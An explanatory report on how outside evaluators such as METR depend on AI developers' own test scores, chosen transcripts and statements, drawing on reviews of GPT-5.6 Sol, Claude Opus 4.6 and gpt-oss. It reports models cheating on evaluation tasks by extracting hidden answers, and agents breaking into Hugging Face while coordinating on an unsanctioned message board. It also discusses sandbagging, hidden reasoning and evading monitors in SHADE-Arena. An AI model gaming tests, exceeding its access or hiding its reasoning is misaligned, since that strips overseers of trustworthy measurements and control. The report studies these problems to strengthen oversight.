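# How Third-Party AI Evaluators Rely on Developers' Own Tests, Data and Statements

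## What does it mean for an outside evaluator to rely on a developer?

Third-party AI evaluation is the assessment of an AI model, or of a company's safety claims about that model, by an organisation that did not build it. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems. The small number of companies that develop these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test them before release. They also let outsiders evaluate them, because a company has an interest in the results of its own tests. Some outside evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Others are private, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that publishes assessments for governments, companies and the public to act on.

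The developer builds the model and knows the most about it. The evaluator examines the model, or the developer's case for its safety, and publishes a conclusion. The readers of that conclusion may be regulators, corporate customers, insurers or members of the public, and they have usually seen little of the evidence.

An *attestation* is an evaluator's signed or published statement that a claim about a model is true, often without the evidence. For example, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it published its view that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information.

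An attestation is supposed to spare the reader from trusting the developer, but it does so only to the extent that the evaluator didn't trust the developer either. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) borrow a phrase for the extreme case, saying that an evaluator who looks only at what the developer chooses to show is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". Few published evaluations rely on the developer that completely, but most involve it in some way. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, of which 12 are labeled "partnership". The three with no company involvement all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

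### Results, data and representations

*Reliance* means that an evaluator bases its own conclusion at least partly on information from the developer. An evaluator that receives a slide deck but would have reached the same conclusion without it has not relied on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" only for confirming that a specific claim is true, and evaluators use much of what developers give them without verifying it in this sense.

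The information comes in three forms. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol drew on all of them.

- A *developer-run result* is a test score, survey or analysis that the developer's own staff produced. METR used benchmark scores from OpenAI in judging how far the model's software skills had advanced.
- *Developer-selected data* are transcripts, logs or documents that the developer chose, filtered, summarised or redacted before handing them over. METR learned of some of the model's misbehaviour from internal incidents that OpenAI shared.
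- A *representation* is a statement of fact by the developer that the evaluator does not observe directly. METR counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company had refrained from training against the model's written reasoning, which METR had no means of watching.

What an evaluator can't see depends on the form of reliance. An evaluator can see a score without seeing the run that produced it, or read every log in a folder without learning what somebody left out. With a representation, the evaluator has only the developer's statement. This is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported test results as very easy to arrange but as providing very little confidence on their own.

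In practice, these categories overlap. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in 2026, it noted that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey, which the report summarized. Such a summary gives results, but it also reflects someone's choice of what to include. Even a test that the evaluator runs itself can use material from the developer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards using malicious queries that OpenAI had provided. The institute got past the safeguards across the whole set, so the choice of queries is very unlikely to have made the model look safer than it was. If the safeguards had held, readers would have wanted to know who chose the queries.

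How much an evaluator relies on the developer can also change during an evaluation. METR planned to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task (in the hours a skilled human would need) that a model completes half the time. But the model cheated often, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR considered neither number robust, so it relied instead on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR could have used OpenAI's scores as a cross-check if it had a good measurement of its own, but it needed them for part of its conclusion because it didn't.

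### Why some reliance is unavoidable

Evaluators rely on the developer most clearly for a model's training history. Most evaluators use an interface to send the model text and get text back. These exchanges do not record which examples the developer trained the model on or which behaviour it rewarded, and the weights do not contain a log either. Two models with quite different training could give identical answers to every question in a test. The developer holds the facts about how it built a model, which Kalkar and colleagues call "upstream" information.

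These facts matter because of how developers now train their models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI trains its reasoning models this way, and they produce a long *chain of thought*, which is text that works through the problem before the answer. Evaluators read that text for signs of deception or *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

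Suppose the grader also marks down any chain of thought that mentions cheating. The model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating and stop mentioning it, since either change raises its score. An evaluator who later reads a chain of thought with no mention of cheating cannot tell which happened. METR has a similar worry about the successors of GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote that it might become more concerned if future models show far fewer bad tendencies, since training could have taught them to evade detection. METR considers this impossible to check in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

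Training can also distort scores more directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for hardware that could verify claims about AI systems, raises the possibility that a developer who knows a test's contents could train a model to underperform on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them. Investigating training can be slow even with access to the records. After OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR called for investigations that would try to trace such behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs. METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported.

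A more ordinary reason is that many evaluators lack the resources to run some tests themselves. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, its staff tested a worst case by retraining the models to see whether a malicious user could make them dangerous in biology or cyberattack. Outside assessors reviewed the methods and results instead of repeating the work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that such experiments take infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major labs have. Some of the material is also hazardous. Developers already keep details of their chemical, biological and nuclear threat scenarios out of public documents, as Brundage and colleagues note, because those details could help someone misuse a model. An evaluator without secure facilities arguably should not hold them either.

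Evaluators also can't reconstruct a training run when they have only a couple of weeks to work. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, for example, took two weeks. METR got access to an early version on 4 November and to another on 7 November. It learned on 11 November that the second version was final, and on 12 November that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

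Some of these limits are unavoidable, such as the absence of a training log from an interface, but others, such as a two-week window, are somebody's decision. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) observes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that access limited to inputs and outputs is not enough for many rigorous audits. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies that hold the information, recommends in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary".

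In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators with privileges close to those of employees, although Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings have already appeared. Embedding should reduce what evaluators have to take on trust but will not eliminate it, because any training records they read will still be ones the developer kept.

### One conclusion, five facts

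An invented case helps to fix the remaining terms. An evaluator tests a model called M and concludes that there is a low risk of M carrying out a serious cyberattack on its own. It has decided in advance to call the risk low if M, at its best, solves fewer than a quarter of 40 realistic break-in tasks. It measured two things itself:

- M solved 3 of the 40 tasks.
- The chains of thought from those attempts contain no sign of sandbagging.

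The developer supplied three more:

- After the developer's staff gave M extra training to bring out its hacking skill, M solved 6 of the 40.
- In 50 logs from M's use inside the company, M never tried to break into anything.
- The developer never trained M against its chain of thought.

A *load-bearing assumption* is one whose failure would change the evaluator's conclusion. The most important one here is the statement about the chain of thought, which the evaluator did not test but needs in order to interpret both of its own measurements. If the statement is false, the clean chains of thought are weak evidence, M may have failed some of the other 37 tasks on purpose, and the score of 3 is only a lower limit on M's ability.

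The developer's score of 6 could be somewhat wrong without changing the conclusion, which would hold if the true figure were 8 but not if it were 10. The evaluator could check the score by *re-performance*, which means repeating the test or calculation itself to see whether it gets the same result. The Frontier Model Forum calls this replication testing and says that assessors usually save it for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. It requires a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, including the exact prompts. The Forum says both are often hard to get.

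Re-performance does not help with the logs. All 50 may be genuine, but the developer may have a 51st, unseen by the evaluator, in which M did try to break into a server. Checking the accuracy of each log, however carefully, does not assure the evaluator of *completeness*, which means that nothing relevant is missing from a body of data.

*Corroboration* is support for a claim from evidence that does not come from the same source. A second letter from the developer about M's training does not corroborate the first, and a second employee who heard the facts from the first adds no corroboration either. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public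 use for weeks without a major incident. This was corroboration because outsiders could observe those weeks of use and the evidence did not come from Anthropic's report.

### Lies, mistakes and narrow answers

The developer may lie, for example by telling the evaluator that it did not train M against its chain of thought when it did. This is hard to guard against, because a company willing to lie about its training can also remove the evidence from its logs. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. Auditors at the lower levels rely more on what the company tells them, and they can rule out significant deception only at the top level. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level one and judge levels three and four not yet feasible. So an evaluator who accepts a developer's statements today is assuming honesty without having tested for it.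 METR does this when it accepts the answers to its assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that it asks a developer to confirm or deny in writing.

A developer can also make honest mistakes, so trusting its good faith does not protect an evaluator from error. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low, and cited a survey of how its staff used its models as support. The report counted one missing response to a question as a negative answer, which METR (2026) pointed out in a review in May. METR also thought the sample was too small, which makes a single miscounted answer matter more.

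The developer may also truthfully answer a narrower question than the one the evaluator asked. Suppose the evaluator asks whether anything in M's training could have taught it to hide its reasoning, and the developer replies that no team set out to penalise the chain of thought. That can be true even if an automatic grader read whole transcripts, including the chain of thought, and marked down every attempt that looked suspicious.

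METR's May review contains a similar real case. Anthropic's argument concerned models that fully automate research. METR objected that a model could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it, and that this too could contribute to the danger. It also found the survey's questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall level of risk. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including the results of METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field of research.

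## What happens when an evaluator depends on tests the developer ran?

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol came to depend on OpenAI's test scores because the model's cheating made METR's own measurement unreliable. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same *harness*, the software through which a model runs commands and works on a task. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways, each treating the cheating attempts differently.

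| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

All three ways of handling these attempts have a problem. Counting an attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as a success credits the model with solving a problem when it may only have found the answer in a hidden file. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots.

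METR considered none of the three figures robust, so it relied instead on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend. From these it inferred that Sol's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model would therefore not enable fully automated AI research. The trend only gives an expectation of how capable the next model will be, so METR needed the scores to tell whether Sol had jumped ahead of it. METR's summary does not name the benchmarks or explain how OpenAI treated cheating on them, and a model that cheats on METR's tasks may well cheat on OpenAI's too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one test, PostTrainBench Lite, in which a language model reviews each attempt and gives zero to any that it classifies as cheating. METR used the same scoring rule to get its 11.3-hour figure, and the rule has the same weakness here.

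METR's conclusion probably still holds despite this. A model that could fully automate AI research would presumably do far better than its rivals on software benchmarks, so OpenAI's scores would have to be badly wrong to hide such a model. But METR's agreement adds less to OpenAI's own evidence than it may seem to. In the system card, OpenAI presents METR's evaluation as external, directly after the results of its own self-improvement tests, though it discloses that METR considered results and incident reports that OpenAI had shared. A reader who treats OpenAI's scores and METR's judgement as separate reasons for confidence may still be counting some of the same evidence twice.

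### The survey of 16 employees

METR examined a developer-run result much more closely in its two 2026 reviews of Anthropic's claims about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, a threshold that triggers further safety requirements. Its automated tests no longer helped much, because Opus 4.6 passed most of them. Anthropic based its decision "primarily" on a survey of 16 technical staff, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model.

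Anthropic asked 16 respondents whether better tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the last five, several of whom had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the result as 0 of 16.

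METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) states that this phrasing "somewhat overstates the results". METR thought the follow-ups might have pressured the five to change their answers, but without a fuller description of how Anthropic had conducted them, it was very uncertain how much this mattered.

METR learned more for its second review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave it summaries of the follow-up conversations but not the conversations themselves, and METR saw no reason to expect that anyone had been strongly pressured. METR also learned that one of the five people had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be right, but it is Anthropic's interpretation of someone else's answer. METR more accurately reported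 that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

METR had already repeated the error in its March review. While criticising how Anthropic had presented the survey, it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It had quoted the original answers from the system card, but nothing in the card indicated that one of the five was different. METR found out only through correspondence with Anthropic.

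Even if every follow-up conversation was fair, the follow-ups could skew the total toward less risk, because Anthropic checked only the answers that implied more risk. If two of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" had also misunderstood the question, and would have answered "likely" if asked again, nobody would have found out.

METR's more serious objection was to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. Fifteen such answers could not by themselves show that the risk was very low, which was the claim Anthropic wanted to support. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

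METR also doubted that the employees could judge the matter well. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity left it skeptical that people give calibrated answers about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially skeptical that people who had spent little time with a model could accurately guess what it could do with better tools. Anthropic had surveyed a broader group than the heavy users it had relied on before, because it thought heavy users might do work that is unusually easy to automate. But it acknowledged that an informed opinion takes substantial experience with the model.

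The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor issue. Another minor issue was that employees had answered a question about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, but Anthropic left out "modest" when it reported the result.

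### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but in the same review it rated Anthropic's reasoning for that claim as having "significant" issues. These judgments are compatible because METR assessed the claim using all the evidence it had, but assessed the reasoning only on what Anthropic had offered to support the claim.

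Some of the additional evidence came from Anthropic, which sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found this meaningful but insufficient. The rest was outside evidence, namely METR's own test results and the model's record in public use. METR wrote that without the outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have raised some of its objections to "critical" if Anthropic had not provided enough.

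A reader who learns only that METR agreed with Anthropic will probably give the survey more credit than METR did. Part of the outside evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. An evaluator working before release can't cite months of uneventful public use, and a model used only inside a company will never have such a record. In either case, the survey's weaknesses would have mattered much more.

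Anthropic did not present the survey as strong evidence. It described its case for ruling out the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and prepared a separate report on the risk of sabotage as a precaution. METR reviewed that report in March and recommended replacing the survey with more rigorous ways of ruling out dangerous capabilities. It believed tests could still put an upper limit on current models' abilities.

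### An error that made the model look worse

The March review also covered SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without a monitoring system noticing. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning and 46% when the model could plan in a hidden space. Anthropic considered 46% roughly the most the model could achieve, but METR expected that additional training could produce higher scores.

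Anthropic then told METR privately that the SHADE-Arena experiments in its report had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability at covert side tasks, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments.

Both conclusions are reasonable. A mistake in one experiment is evidence about how carefully the company ran its others, whether the mistake raised or lowered the score. METR had no corrections for most of those other experiments, and an error there could just as easily have made the model look safer than it was.

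METR's reassurance also depended on Anthropic's judgment that the true score was lower. Readers of the system card had less information than METR. By 6 March, the card's list of corrections included changes of a fraction of a percentage point to several general benchmark scores, but no change to the SHADE-Arena results.

### What an evaluator needs to know about a score

METR learned of the SHADE-Arena problems because Anthropic volunteered the information. An evaluator can't count on developers to do this, so it should find out how a developer produced a score before using it. Six facts about that process matter in almost every case, and each has an example from the Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.6 evaluations.

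| Fact about the score | Example of why it matters | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | On three tests related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, later versions of Opus 4.6 scored low because they often refused. A version without harmlessness training scored highly. | Anthropic |
| Prompts and harness | GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, in a standard harness and 64.7% in OpenAI's own. | Anthropic |
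| Effort setting | Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% on the same benchmark at low effort and 65.4% at maximum effort. | Anthropic |
| Scoring rule | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours or over 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. | METR |
| Exclusions | OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, because of infrastructure problems. | OpenAI |
| Failed runs | An automated check of Anthropic's research tests found grading failures and problems with how the model submitted its work. | Anthropic |

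Along with the scoring rule, an evaluator needs to know how many attempts the model had at each task. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on a measure that allows 30 tries at each. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in 30 tries is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. OpenAI scored CVE-Bench by how often the models succeeded on a single try, because it wanted to measure consistency. Both measures are legitimate, but an evaluator who compared a score of one kind with a score of the other could easily misjudge which model was better at hacking.

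An evaluator can easily calculate how much an exclusion could matter. A model that solved 30 of the 34 CVE-Bench tasks that OpenAI ran would score 88%. On all 40, it could score anywhere from 75% to 90%, depending on the six that OpenAI didn't run. Those six tasks could change whether the model reaches an evaluator's threshold of 80%, but not a threshold of 50%.

Some tests include problems that are impossible to solve under the test conditions. These problems lower every model's score, including that of a model capable enough to be dangerous. OpenAI dropped an older test of research ability from its GPT-5.6 evaluations after finding such problems in it.

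Whether an error is reassuring depends on what the score is for. A developer advertising a model benefits from a high score, while one arguing that a model is below a danger threshold benefits from a low score. In its tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic cautiously counted the highest score that any version of Opus 4.6 achieved. An evaluator should also not assume that maximum effort gives the highest score. On MCP-Atlas, another benchmark in the same system card, Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at maximum effort and 62.7% one setting lower. OpenAI now publishes scores across a range of effort settings, which makes such cases visible.

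Anthropic argued that the failed runs did not change its overall picture of the model, partly because it ran each research test 30 times and mostly reported the best result. Reporting the best result protects against occasional crashes, since one clean run out of 30 is enough, but not against a fault that affects every run, such as a grader that always rejects a correct answer in an unexpected format. The evaluator would need to see the failed runs to know which kind of failure had occurred.

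An evaluator should also ask whether the model trained on the test. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which had wrongly stated that the model trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. The model's training data had also included the public test questions. The company replaced a chart of scores on those questions with scores on a separate set that it had not used in training.

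Scores can change after publication too. In March 2026, a better method of detecting cheating lowered Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a web research test, from 83.97% to 83.73%. The same method lowered the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6's score in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from 74.72% to 74.01%. These changes are tiny, but Anthropic rechecked only each model's best-scoring single-agent setup, so the other single-agent results may still include some cheating that the older method missed.

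### Whether the developer's tests are better anyway

A developer could reply that its own results are still the best available, because it has more computing power than an outside evaluator, knows the model better and doesn't have to finish in two weeks. Showing that a model can't do something dangerous requires trying hard to make it do so, and an outsider with poor tools may get a low score from a model that could do it with better ones.

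There is good evidence for this. The seven-point gap between harnesses for GPT-5.2-Codex came from testing the model with OpenAI's own software. An experimental set of tools more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance on one of Anthropic's tests, which is to make code run faster. Developers can also build tests from material that outsiders don't have. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on 41 real bugs from its internal research that had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. OpenAI also used what it calls its "field-leading" training technology in its worst-case retraining of gpt-oss.

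However, the argument assumes that the developer used its advantages, and METR found that Anthropic had not always done so. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 had limited ability to reason in ways that a monitor could not follow. METR objected that the evidence was limited and that Anthropic had not tried to bring out the ability with methods such as additional training. On another test, of whether a model can misbehave so rarely that testers miss it, Anthropic itself concluded that it had not got the model to show its full ability, and it had no alternative test ready.

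Developers can be rushed too. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software for the model's own evaluations and analyse the results. It acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could use such access to influence the tests, but did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. That reasoning is somewhat circular if the finding relied on any evaluations whose software the model had helped to fix.

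Computing power also can't fix a poorly designed question. Even if Anthropic had surveyed every researcher it employs, the lowest answer option would still have been "below 50%".

An outside test can be useful even when it is less powerful than the developer's, because a different method may catch what the developer's method misses. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as a reason for letting outside assessors choose their own methods. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor. This was one of METR's reasons for doubting that Anthropic's alignment tests had caught every kind of misbehaviour. METR disclosed that its comparison was flawed because it had used different infrastructure for the two models and had not checked them for cheating in the same way. Outside evaluators need to report the details of their scores just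 as developers do.

If the developer gets a higher score than the evaluator on a dangerous skill, the evaluator should therefore normally accept it as the better estimate of what the model can do, because the developer had better tools for drawing out the model's abilities and little reason to exaggerate the danger. For example, the invented model M from earlier solved 6 tasks in the developer's tests and 3 in the evaluator's. If the developer's score is lower, its better tools are no reason to prefer that score, and the evaluator should find out why the developer got less out of the model than an outsider did.

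An evaluator that can't repeat a test can still review how the developer ran it, as METR did for gpt-oss. Over several weeks, OpenAI shared records of the test runs and details of its retraining method. METR (2025) responded with 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its internal safety advisory group. Such a review is much more informative than accepting a score, but OpenAI decided which recommendations were in scope. They had to propose additional tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous capabilities, and they had to be relevant to catastrophic risk. OpenAI also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, so even a serious flaw was out of scope if it would take longer to fix.

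## What goes wrong when the developer chooses the data?

In the gpt-oss review, METR knew which recommendations OpenAI had ruled out of scope. But an evaluator that receives a set of transcripts may not know which ones the developer left out. Each transcript records one run of a model, including its instructions, its reasoning and the commands it ran. The evaluator usually wants to know how often a model misbehaves, or whether it ever does, and the answer depends as much on the transcripts it didn't receive as on those it did.

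Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts and the model misbehaves in 100 of them. An evaluator reads 200, chosen at random. Each has a 99% chance of containing no misbehavior, so the chance that all 200 contain none is roughly 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, and the evaluator will probably find the problem.

Now suppose the developer first runs a filter that removes 90 of the 100 bad transcripts. That leaves 10 among 9,910, and a random sample of 200 will miss all of them about 82% of the time, even though the evaluator samples and reads as carefully as before. To bring the risk of missing the problem back to 13%, the evaluator would have to read about 1,800 transcripts. If the filter had removed all 100, the evaluator would find nothing even if it read every transcript it received.

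A developer can leave out evidence of misbehavior without meaning to hide it. For example, it might drop every run that crashed because an unfinished run seems uninformative. If the model misbehaves mostly in long runs, and long runs crash most often, this would remove most of the transcripts that show misbehavior.

### Selection, filtering, summarising and redaction

When a developer chooses which records to hand over, the evaluator can't tell how typical they are. The evaluator can learn a lot from 50 clean logs if the developer has only 60, but very little if it has 50 million. Selection can also make a model look worse than it is, for example if the developer hands over the most serious incidents and the evaluator assumes they are typical.

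*Filtering* removes some of the records, and the evaluator can't see what the missing ones have in common. A developer might, for good legal reasons, remove every transcript that contains a customer's personal data and leave the evaluator with mostly internal tests.

*Summarising* hides the exact words. This was a problem with the summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations about its staff survey, because pressure often comes from how a person phrases a question.

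*Redaction* removes passages from a document. If the developer marks each cut, redaction is the least misleading of these practices, because the evaluator knows that something is missing and can ask about it.

### How METR reviewed Anthropic's redactions

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and gave METR the full text alongside the version it planned to publish. It asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed them on four criteria:

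- *Scope*: what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- *Justification*: whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave publicly.
- *Balance*: whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- *Materiality*: whether any of the cuts mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The cuts were relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and the status of its internal research. Anthropic marked each cut in the public text. METR agreed that the removed information was either commercially sensitive or open to misuse.

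Materiality was the most informative criterion. METR's view of how capable Opus 4 was, and of whether the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1, depended partly on redacted details about how the models differed. One was an estimate of the increase in *effective compute*, the amount of computation a fixed set of algorithms would have needed to reach the same performance. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the estimate but recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had withheld. The public report then disclosed that METR had received such an estimate. METR could not directly verify the estimate, so it had to rely on Anthropic for its accuracy, and readers, who could not see the figure, had to rely on METR's account of it.

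METR used the same criteria in March 2026 for the report on Opus 4.6, which had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained only commercially sensitive information, not intellectual property. Anthropic gave "public safety reasons" for the fifth, and METR would have preferred the label to mention operational security too. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them with little downside.

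Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not assess whether each piece of information in those answers belonged in the public report. Some of the answers changed METR's assessment. For example, Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research, and METR originally objected that Anthropic needed to analyse why. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause, but readers cannot see that explanation.

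The four criteria also apply only to information that the developer wrote down and then cut. If Anthropic's staff had never mentioned an incident in the full text, there would have been no redaction for METR to assess. METR now puts a one-line statement about redactions at the top of some publications. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that apart from cuts noted in the text, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". The statement is useful, but it can't cover information that METR never received.

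Anthropic could also edit METR's review. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and it said that none of its major conclusions depended on the removed information. Anthropic also had the right to veto the whole review. A veto is a form of selection, since published reviews may be more favorable than vetoed ones. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR disclose from the start that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants to limit developers to redactions in future.

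### The training environments that a scan missed

The same review gives an example of an unintentional gap. A reinforcement learning *environment* is a training task together with the software that scores the model's attempts. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its environments for any that might reward seeking power. METR first considered the information about this scan a significant issue. After Anthropic privately shared more about the results, along with a human review and additional scans, METR downgraded the issue to minor.

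Anthropic also told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. The other 96% would be a good guide to these if the failures were random, but the scan might have failed on unusually long or complicated environments, where a bad incentive could plausibly be hardest to spot. Anthropic's staff did a basic check and concluded that the unscanned environments did not look more worrying than the others. METR wrote that this "substantially reduced our uncertainty".

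That seems fair, since the check addressed the right question, though METR was relying on Anthropic's account of it. A weakness in the scan's instructions may have mattered more. METR thought the instructions should more explicitly cover the incentives that an environment's scoring creates, and such a flaw would affect the 96% too. METR recommended that Anthropic use several AI models for such scans, have people check the results, and deliberately try to fool the process.

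Sometimes the developer has not looked at most of its own records. METR recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its programming tool Claude Code from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. If the monitored 10% is chosen at random, a single bad session has a 90% chance of not being monitored. The developer can then truthfully report that its monitoring found nothing.

### How much of the evidence OpenAI's investigators had

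Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, measured how much of the relevant data OpenAI had given them. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the two main kinds of evidence: the messages the agents had sent each other on an unsanctioned message board, and the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

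| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI chose them | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, later about 285 | Searches for signs of the break-in | Not yet measured |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | The same | Roughly 30% of the agents' activity |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | Mainly a text search for use of the message board | A bit over 90% of activity on the board |

On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message board entries. They asked for more, and OpenAI provided about 200 further transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how OpenAI had assembled the data. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set, but were also willing to continue with what they had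 if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data, saying that reconstructing all of it would take substantially longer.

They learned on the second visit that OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. This search could only find activity that matched what OpenAI already knew about the attack. It was not designed to make the agents look good, and if anything it favoured the most incriminating transcripts.

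To estimate what was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the transcript in which an agent wrote it. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators traced only three of those. A more detailed search by OpenAI traced six of the fifteen. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. The true share was probably slightly higher, because the search missed some matches.

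For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It provided every transcript from the relevant tests between 7 and 13 July that contained a string made up of the board's location and the two letters that began agents' messages. This returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They drew another 100 random messages and traced 99 to an agent in the new set. They estimated that these agents accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it because many were incomplete.

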